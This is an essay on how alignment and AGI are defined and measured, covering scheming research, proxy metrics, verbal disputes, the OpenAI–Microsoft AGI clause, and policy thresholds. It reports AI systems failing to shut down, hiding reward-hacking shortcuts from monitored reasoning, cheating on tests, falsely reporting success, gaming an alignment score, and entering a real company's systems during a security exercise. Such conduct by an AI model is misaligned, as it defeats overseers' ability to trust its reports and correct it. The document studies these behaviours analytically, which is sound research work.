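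A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers and others took such moments as evidence of language, but they had not worked out what would count as evidence or how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk, recorded all of Nim's interactions with his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for this research disappeared.

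Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretations. One study of models playing chess against a strong program defined a "hack" to include unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have just played badly. In other studies, models given conflicting instructions, such as to finish some problems and to shut down, sometimes failed to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If its recommendations are similarly inconsistent, its failure to shut down is weaker evidence of a wish to survive.

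This field already had a definition of scheming but no agreed account of what would count as evidence of it, so a definition is not enough to make research easy to evaluate. It may not be necessary either. Terrace needed a more mundane explanation of Nim's behaviour and records that could test it, but he didn't have to settle what language is.

Some later work has the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. For example, when Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins in 2026, it reran them with edited evidence to see what changed. Funders can use standards like these to reject bad studies, but not to choose between two agendas that both produce sound studies.

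### A proxy that improved while behaviour got worse

In October 2026, Google described its analysis of a small training run, not part of any released model, in which an apparent improvement was misleading. The run penalised shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures below are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

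| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

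The measures differ somewhat even on openness. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in words about them. The model may have mentioned many shortcuts more briefly or in milder terms.

This run shows how badly a proxy can mislead. The model apparently took more shortcuts, which made it less reliable, and hid more of them, which made it harder to supervise. Hardly any definition of alignment would count that as progress, so judging the result doesn't require an agreed one.

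### Measuring temperature before defining it

Scientists can sometimes measure something before they define it. They used thermometers for more than two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a theoretical definition of temperature in 1848. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by feel. The first instruments for measuring it had no proper scale, but they matched sensation well enough for people to trust them, and then to use them to correct sensation. If someone moves one hand from cold water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, while the instrument gives a single reading.

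To put numbers on a thermometer, scientists needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early suggestions included the melting of butter and the heat of the human body. Boiling water worked better, but its temperature varied somewhat with the vessel and how vigorously it boiled. The steam above the water had a steadier temperature, so scientists started using that.

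They still couldn't be sure about the numbers between the fixed points, because to check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted. Thermometers with the same fixed points gave different readings depending on the liquid inside. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers were more consistent, so he preferred air. Thomson's theory later let physicists correct the small errors that remained in gas thermometers.

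Measuring progress doesn't always require a definition. Scientists can begin with a rough measure, use it to improve the theory, and then use the theory to improve the measure. But they need some clear cases to start from and some way to notice when a measure is wrong.

### Whether alignment has fixed points

Alignment has some clear cases. Nearly everyone would call the bill-paying agent that forges a manager's approval misaligned with its company, so a test that scored this agent above an honest one would plainly be wrong.

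Researchers can also create clear cases by training a fault into a model, then check whether a test finds it. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. These models are perhaps the closest thing to a fixed standard for judging a test, because the researchers know about the fault independently of the test.

Regnault's check also has a counterpart in AI evaluation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should agree more with each other than with scores on tests of other things. Ren and colleagues' results show why agreement alone isn't enough. Benchmarks for ethics, truthfulness and helpful conversation may rank models similarly because they all measure general capability.

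Researchers can also measure a trait without deciding whether it is misaligned. For example, they could agree that a training method makes a model refuse more requests but disagree about whether that is good. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for describing which pressures make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo's researchers hope that measurements will give people a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

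However, the comparison with temperature fails in three ways. One is that a model, unlike water, may recognise a test and behave differently. Training against a measure can also make the measure worse, as it did in Google's run.

Measures can also fail outside the range in which people have checked them. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. He put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 degrees Fahrenheit, when it is about 1,760. Tests that work on today's models could be just as wrong about much more capable ones. Later scientists could safely correct Wedgwood's error, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overly optimistic assessment of a very advanced AI could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

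Finally, fixed points are more useful for studying deception or hidden goals than for choosing an alignment target. Choosing a target means deciding which behaviour is right, and scientists who argued about boiling water didn't have to decide how hot water ought to be. People who disagree about whether an assistant should sell cigarettes to a woman who wants to quit have no clear case to use as a fixed point.

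### Naming the problem first

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long worked on risks from advanced AI, puts much more weight on definitions. He has written that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that researchers are still confused about how to name the alignment problem.

In one thought experiment, Soares imagines a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories and laboratories, and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. The goal is easy to define, because diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Soares argues that nobody knows how to write this program, even with so much computing power.

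If he is right, researchers would need both agreement on what an AI should do and a precise account of what makes a system pursue one goal rather than another. The argument about evaluating research leaves out the second requirement because it treats "the definition of alignment" as one missing item.

Christiano admitted that his definition was imprecise but expected it to correspond to some more precise concept, though he thought this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress. Similarly, the best definition of temperature came late in its history.

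The choice between these approaches depends partly on how much harm mistakes could do. With today's models, researchers can usually try a rough measure, find out where it fails and replace it, which favours Christiano's approach. Soares's approach makes more sense for an AI so powerful that there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. One risk of his approach is that a precise definition can still be unhelpful. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, for example, is exact, but its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine.

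### Comparing two agendas

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, such as how it represents facts or goals. In training on written principles, developers write rules for a model's behavior and train it to follow them. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers say what they are trying to align and what it should conform to. The answers determine what counts as progress for each agenda.

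| Meaning of alignment | Interpretability makes progress if it | Training on principles makes progress if it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks reliably | Helps developers correct bad outputs | Makes outputs follow the rules that developers chose |
| Avoiding undesirable social effects | Helps find the causes of harm in real use | Reduces that harm, which depends on the rules being good ones |
| Avoiding an AI takeover | Detects dangerous goals that behaviour doesn't reveal | Changes what very advanced systems pursue as well as what they write |
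| Trying to do what the operator wants | Shows what a model is trying to do | Makes the model try to serve its operator |

The same result can count as progress under one definition and a setback under another. A model that learns a rule against helping with fraud may do less harm to society, but it will be less aligned with an operator who wants to commit fraud.

An example shows how far people can compare the two agendas. Suppose researchers have 100 models and have planted a harmful hidden goal in ten of them. An interpretability tool finds eight of the ten and raises no false alarms, so the developer can withhold those eight. Training on principles removes the goal from only five of the ten. All 100 models also give bad medical advice in 6% of their replies. Training reduces this to 2%, while the tool does not change the rate.

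| | Hidden goals remaining | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 10 models | 6% of replies |
| Interpretability tool | 2 models | 6% of replies |
| Training on principles | 5 models | 2% of replies |

Someone who mainly wants to prevent a takeover would probably prefer the tool, and someone who wants reliable answers would prefer the training. Both can sensibly compare the agendas, but neither can produce a ranking that the other has to accept. Even the comparison of hidden goals assumes that planted goals resemble the ones that might arise by accident.

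An agreed definition might not produce a single ranking either, because the two methods serve different purposes. If the tool still found four in five of the hidden goals that survived training, using both would leave one model with a hidden goal. Doctors agree fairly well about what health is, but whether a hospital should spend its next million dollars on X-ray machines or antibiotics still depends on what it already has.

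### Alignment tasks with a score

Some alignment research does have a score that everyone can check. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment from 2026 in which AI agents worked on such a task. The aim was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

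PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

Here the best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on the correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% on the test, the best possible score is 80%, and the strong model scores 75% with the new method, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. People who define alignment differently can still agree that the agents beat the researchers on this measure.

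It is less clear how much the agents' methods would help with alignment. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When they tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point and could have been due to chance. They suspected they had not drawn enough information out of the model, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

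The agents also raised the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it didn't need the weak model's judgements. Limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations that agents can't exploit is becoming the main bottleneck, in place of having and testing ideas.

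By August 2026, agents were working on tasks closer to what most people mean by alignment, such as making a model less deceptive without making it less capable. The tasks covered ten kinds of failure. The agents' best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is encouraging evidence that the methods do more than fit one test, but the researchers still had to choose the ten failures and how to test for them.

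Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. They think fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. Researchers can measure a model's mathematical ability directly, but they can't safely give a very advanced AI the opportunity to do something catastrophic and watch whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies.

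AI agents could make this worse by producing research that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors, but if agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain may be mainly those that reviewers tend to miss.

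Combining the results of several tests is also difficult. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of the models that are pursuing a hidden goal. If the tests fail independently, only one such model in 1,000 will pass all three. If they all miss the same models, one in ten will. The passing scores look the same in both cases, so anyone assessing safety has to judge how the tests' errors are related.

Bowkis and colleagues have a fairly definite goal: to estimate the probability that the next AI system is pursuing a hidden objective. People could agree completely on that goal and still not know whether the probability was one in 1,000 or one in ten, so this difficulty doesn't come from a disputed definition.

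## Why the public debate continues

Two researchers can agree on what a hidden goal is and still disagree about how likely a model is to have one. Public arguments about AGI and alignment are harder to sort out because people who use the same word may disagree about its meaning, the facts, values, or all three.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers starts *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does he go round the squirrel? He passes north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they can only disagree about what "go round" means.

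Verbal disputes are often harder to recognise than this one, so Chalmers proposes a test:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Ask the parties for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original claim.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal.
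4. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, ban that too and repeat.

People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree without using the word "murderer", for example about whether he attacked his former wife with a knife. But if people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet can't use "planet", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about. They might disagree about whether astronomers should choose the terms most useful to science, but Chalmers doesn't count this, because resolving it would settle the argument only by settling what "planet" should mean.

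The test can go wrong if the ban leaves too few words. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Anyone who bans "fair" should therefore still allow "wrong" and "ought".

The table applies the test to two claims. One is that AGI is here, which people said about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The other is that Claude Opus 4.7 is aligned, although during a security test it mistook a real company for part of the exercise and entered its systems.

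| Banned word | What the parties can say without it | Do they still disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Astra can attempt an open-ended range of requests | No |
| AGI | It can't wash dishes or repair a roof | No |
| AGI | It would do well at long, messy tasks that nobody had tuned it for | Yes; tests could settle this |
| AGI | Systems like it will soon do most office work | Yes; this is a forecast |
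| Aligned | Opus 4.7 seems to have thought it had permission | Mostly not |
| Aligned | Its developers did not want it to enter the company's systems | No |
| Aligned | It would be as careless in ordinary use | Yes; tests could help |
| Aligned | A company should not release a model that makes this mistake | Yes; this depends partly on values |

Both disputes are therefore partly about words. How much of the disagreement would disappear without the disputed term depends on who is arguing. Agüera y Arcas and ARC Prize could agree about nearly everything if they stopped using the term AGI, while Marcus and Huang would probably still disagree about how reliable Astra is. Marcus's complaint about corporate fiat is more like the question of how astronomers should choose their terms.

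### When a word is worth fighting over

A verbal dispute can still matter. One of Chalmers's examples is "torture", because a community's decision to call an act torture may greatly change how people regard it. The meaning of a word also matters when a law or contract depends on it.

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) opens with a case from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary meets cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise, but they apply it to different people and actions. The two sides seem to disagree, but if each side's "good" just meant whatever that side praises, both could be right, as when one person uses "bank" to mean a river bank and another to mean a financial one.

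In such cases people may be arguing over how to use the word. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett use that name for exchanges in which speakers negotiate which concept a word should express, or where to draw a vague boundary, without making contradictory claims. The speakers can appear to be discussing only the facts. On this account, someone who says "Astra is AGI" can be proposing that we call systems like Astra AGI, and someone who replies "No, it isn't" can be rejecting that proposal.

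In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about values are negotiations over how to use a word. But he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of the social role it already has. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques objects that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. That seems right for AI, since people can disagree about whether to release a dangerous model without disputing any word, and two engineers can argue over what counts as a "stable" version of a program without disagreeing about values. Negotiation over words is therefore only part of the explanation for the continuing debate, and it is most plausible where something clearly depends on the word.

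### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on the term AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

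The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, including "most economically valuable work". Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The vagueness of "most" therefore gave OpenAI useful leeway at Microsoft's risk.

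OpenAI also had a reason to avoid defining AGI too exactly. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarises a WIRED report about an unpublished OpenAI paper that sorted AI into five levels of general ability. Anonymous sources told WIRED that specific claims in the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and that people inside the company cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold the paper back.

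In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In the account that Willison quotes, this profit is the whole test, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work.

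Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements alongside a mediocre chatbot, while a brilliant system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody might still have had to judge what a system could earn. The threshold probably protected Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

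The terms changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year, and that Microsoft seemed to win several concessions. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

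The verdict mattered less than before because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived. But verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, and it would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* says that the companies did not reveal who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. They had agreed on who would judge, which can be enough for a contract to work, but the public had no way to predict the judgement.

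In February 2026, when other companies were investing in OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later the companies changed the terms. OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports that inference.

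Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* said the theoretical debate would almost inevitably become a contractual dispute. The companies then removed much of that risk by tying the payments to a date and a sum of money, which accountants can check.

People kept arguing about AGI after the contract clause ended in April, which suggests that the contract was not the main reason for the debate. About four months later, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that Brockman was announcing a new era. The end of the clause may have made this easier, since OpenAI could now use the term without threatening its partner's rights. People outside the two companies had never had a stake in the contract, but many still cared about who deserved credit for AGI and what governments should do about it.

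### Writing the words into policy

In a statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI says it wants all AI development halted until "the alignment problem has been solved". A government that adopted this policy would need a way to tell when to lift the ban. If alignment means doing tasks reliably, a company could ask to resume work as soon as its models nearly always followed instructions. If alignment means avoiding an AI takeover, the government would need evidence about what much more capable systems would pursue, but nobody could build those systems during the ban to find out.

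Großmann thinks nobody can certify alignment once and for all. He cites a proof about checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For simple neural networks, this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. For systems that can run any program, no general method can exist. A finite number of tests also can't generally establish what a system will do over an unlimited range of inputs.

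These results apply to the worst cases, and Großmann accepts that particular systems may be easier to check. The results would make MIRI's condition impossible to meet only if "solved" meant a guarantee covering every input and every system, but it could mean something weaker. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines without proof that they are safe for every patient, because they have decided what evidence they will accept.

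A defender of MIRI could add that vagueness matters less when the default is to wait. If experts can't agree on whether someone has solved alignment, development stays stopped, and a person who thinks extinction is a real possibility would prefer that to resuming too early. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would see the delay as years of lost medical and economic progress. An exact test would show people what they were supporting, though it would not resolve that disagreement. Without such a test, two people can both back a ban "until alignment is solved" when one expects it to last three years and the other a century.

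The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This wording is no more precise than the "general" in AGI, but the Act's preamble adds that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its developers trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision (learning from data without human labels).

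The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, so a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations may be as capable as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, especially if its developers used better methods. To allow for such errors, the Act lets a company argue that its model doesn't belong in the group, and lets the European Commission add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Like the age of majority, the threshold is a line that people chose because it was useful to have one. Regulators can apply these rules without deciding whether any model is AGI.

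The Act sets no such threshold for alignment. The drafters could count arithmetic operations, but they had no comparable measure of how well a model conforms to someone's intentions. The preamble lists unintended problems of control related to "alignment with human intent" among the possible risks, but it doesn't specify whose intent or how closely a model must conform to it. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so they and the regulators have to work out what alignment requires in each case.

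### Whether vagueness is useful

Some critics suspect that these words stay vague because vagueness helps the people who use them. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that unites different groups behind a goal hardly anyone opposes. Nearly everyone can support AI that is "aligned with human values" because the phrase leaves open which values and whose. In Laclau's theory, such words also help to maintain power, as groups compete to define them.

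Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" can go without a clear meaning only while the goal stays abstract. Training a model requires data, and whoever collects it must decide whether to ask raters about something broad, such as which reply is better, or something specific, such as honesty. They must also decide whether to give the raters a detailed definition or let them use their own.

Developers have made these choices very differently. In one study, raters judged how closely a text aligned with a human value such as morality, but were given no definition of alignment or morality. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's reviewers detailed guidelines, with examples and difficult cases, on subjects such as political controversy. Both projects produced data for "alignment", but the study recorded its raters' own ideas of morality, while OpenAI's data recorded how well its reviewers applied the company's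 rules.

This is good evidence that the word conceals choices, but not that anyone keeps it vague on purpose. Many of the developers whom Kirk and colleagues discuss published detailed guidelines, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to hide their choices. Researchers may also need a name for a goal before they understand it well enough to define it.

Better evidence would be a case in which someone avoided a definition that would have hurt their interests. OpenAI's unpublished paper on levels of AI may be one. The Decoder reports another possible case, in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point. This lets them choose the test after they know what they have built. Altman also called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025,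 when OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still depended on the term.

There are incentives both to announce AGI and to deny it. A company that wants investors or prestige may gain by announcing it, but under the old contract Microsoft would have gained by denying it. A developer might also deny that its model is AGI to avoid regulation, and a sceptic who has spent years predicting failure may be slow to admit success. Vague definitions make all these positions easier to defend, which may help explain why the dispute lasts. These incentives don't show which side is right, since a claim can be true even if the person making it gains from it.

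### Two research communities

Even among researchers, people who use "alignment" differently often work in separate groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They describe AI safety as centred on very capable systems and existential risk, and AI ethics as centred on present harms and social bias. They used keywords and a language model to find papers in each field, then looked at who had written papers together.

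In one study, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Random pairing between groups of these sizes would give about 50%, so there is a real divide. But the 83.1% apparently excludes authors whose work matched keywords from both fields. Such authors made up 51% of those with two or more papers, so the figure may describe only the more specialised half.

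Another of Roytburg and Miller's findings, that the connection between the two fields is fragile, is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned to authors at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, as happens in many fields. The study also didn't measure how often the two groups cite each other, and people can use the work of researchers they have never written with.

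The divide is partly about whose harms deserve attention. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Direct harms to society came up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

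These figures depend partly on how Silva sorted the papers. Each paper could belong to only one category. Ethics included discrimination, while safety covered dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would usually count as ethics. The analysis is better evidence of how attention has shifted between the categories than of whether safety researchers ignore race.

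Silva's argument about company policy doesn't depend on this sorting. AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them hold back a model or add safeguards. Most cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no such trigger for racial discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere. Even without the word "safety", the two sides would still disagree about whether widespread discrimination should be enough to stop a release. They also have a reason to keep fighting over the word if, as Silva argues, these frameworks influence which tests companies build and which research gets funding.

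### What perfect definitions would leave

The discrimination example supports the opposing view, that most of the public debate is about facts and values and would continue even with perfect definitions. Jha and colleagues trace the rival meanings of alignment to different expectations about where harm will come from and different moral priorities. On this view, the definitions result from those differences. Someone who fears an AI takeover defines alignment by a system's goals, while someone who worries about discrimination defines it by the system's social effects. Even if they used the same definition, they would still want to fund different research.

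The fairness debate is the best evidence that disagreement can continue after terms are precisely defined. ProPublica and Northpointe both used exact measures, and ten years later people still disagree about which one courts should care about. AGI forecasts also give some support, since people who agree on the definition and the data can still expect AGI at very different times.

Wording alone can have large effects, as when two nearly equivalent questions about AI produced forecasts 69 years apart. A dispute can also be about substance for two experts but only about words for most people who repeat it. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived may think a machine can now do any job, while someone who hears a denial may think little has changed since 2023. Neither belief follows from what Agüera y Arcas or ARC Prize claims.

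However, better definitions might not reduce the debate. Chalmers points out that people sometimes agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently. This may be true of many people who want AI "aligned with human values" and of some who would stop development until alignment is solved. If they had to state their aims without the word "alignment", they could find that they disagree more than they thought.

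## Replacing the disputed words with narrower ones

People who give up a disputed word can choose a replacement by explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. Carnap wrote in 1950 that people should first make the old concept as clear as they can with informal explanations and examples (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). When he did this for "probability", he found that it could mean either how strongly evidence supports a claim or how often something happens in the long run.

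He had four standards for a good replacement:

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though large differences are allowed.
- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps people state general laws, theorems or predictions.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three standards permit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity comes last, as a way to choose between candidates that already meet the other standards.

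Astronomers did something like this in August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted on the word "planet". The new definition requires a planet in the solar system to orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to be nearly round, and have cleared other bodies from the region around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition. The definition is more exact than the old usage but fairly similar to it, since it keeps eight of the nine familiar planets. The vote only settled how astronomers would use the word, and didn't change what they knew about Pluto's orbit and size. Some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet without disputing any of those facts.

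The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to using explication on philosophical problems, comparing it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Philosophers usually take him to mean that explication changes the subject, though Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, thinks this reading is unfair to Strawson. Either way, the objection matters for AI, because a translator who asks whether AGI will take her job doesn't get an answer if someone replaces "AGI" with a score on a programming test.

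Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that some jobs need a special tool. This is a good defence of narrow terms if people remember what each term is for.

### Doing without "AGI"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that "AGI" has become almost useless. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was clear enough as a direction in the early 2000s, when each AI system could do only one thing, such as filter spam. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Her argument is much like Irving's point about driving to "Chicago", but she also proposes what to say instead.

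She thinks people mainly use "AGI" for two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for that they can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The other is to predict a great change, and for that she recommends naming the milestone that would cause it:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
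- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, and so could do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

This is an improvement because someone can say that they expect the first milestone soon and the fourth never. However, the list reduces ambiguity more than vagueness. Judging whether a system is "as adaptable as people" still requires choosing which tasks to consider, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

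The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave another reason to look at separate abilities, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). AI is strong in some areas and weak in others, so it may already have dangerous abilities while falling short of general intelligence. Testing for danger only after AGI arrives could therefore be too late.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it had immediate effects. They expect AGI to be neither obvious when it arrives nor immediate in its effects. In their view, businesses and governments need years or decades to put a technology to use, so a company's announcement of AGI would give them no reason to change their plans.

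They also explain why definitions of AGI keep disappointing people. People care about AGI because of its effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system. If the definition is based on effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, whether a system meets it depends on what society allows. An AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. A definition based on humanlike thinking is hard to check, and one based on benchmarks encourages developers to optimise for the benchmarks. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

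The weakest part of their argument is the claim that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences. When they wrote it, Microsoft could still have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology after such a declaration. Their forecast of slow effects could also be wrong if AI greatly speeds up AI research. They accept this possibility and want early warning of it, but they point out that definitions of AGI don't provide one, since a system could meet them without being able to improve itself, or be able to improve itself without meeting them.

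In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and others made a related argument, that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal". They worry, among other things, that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. They recommend pursuing several more specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. This would require more than a change of vocabulary, because a field that drops the word could still put all its money into one kind of system.

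### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The best-known narrower measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
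2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

In simplified form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

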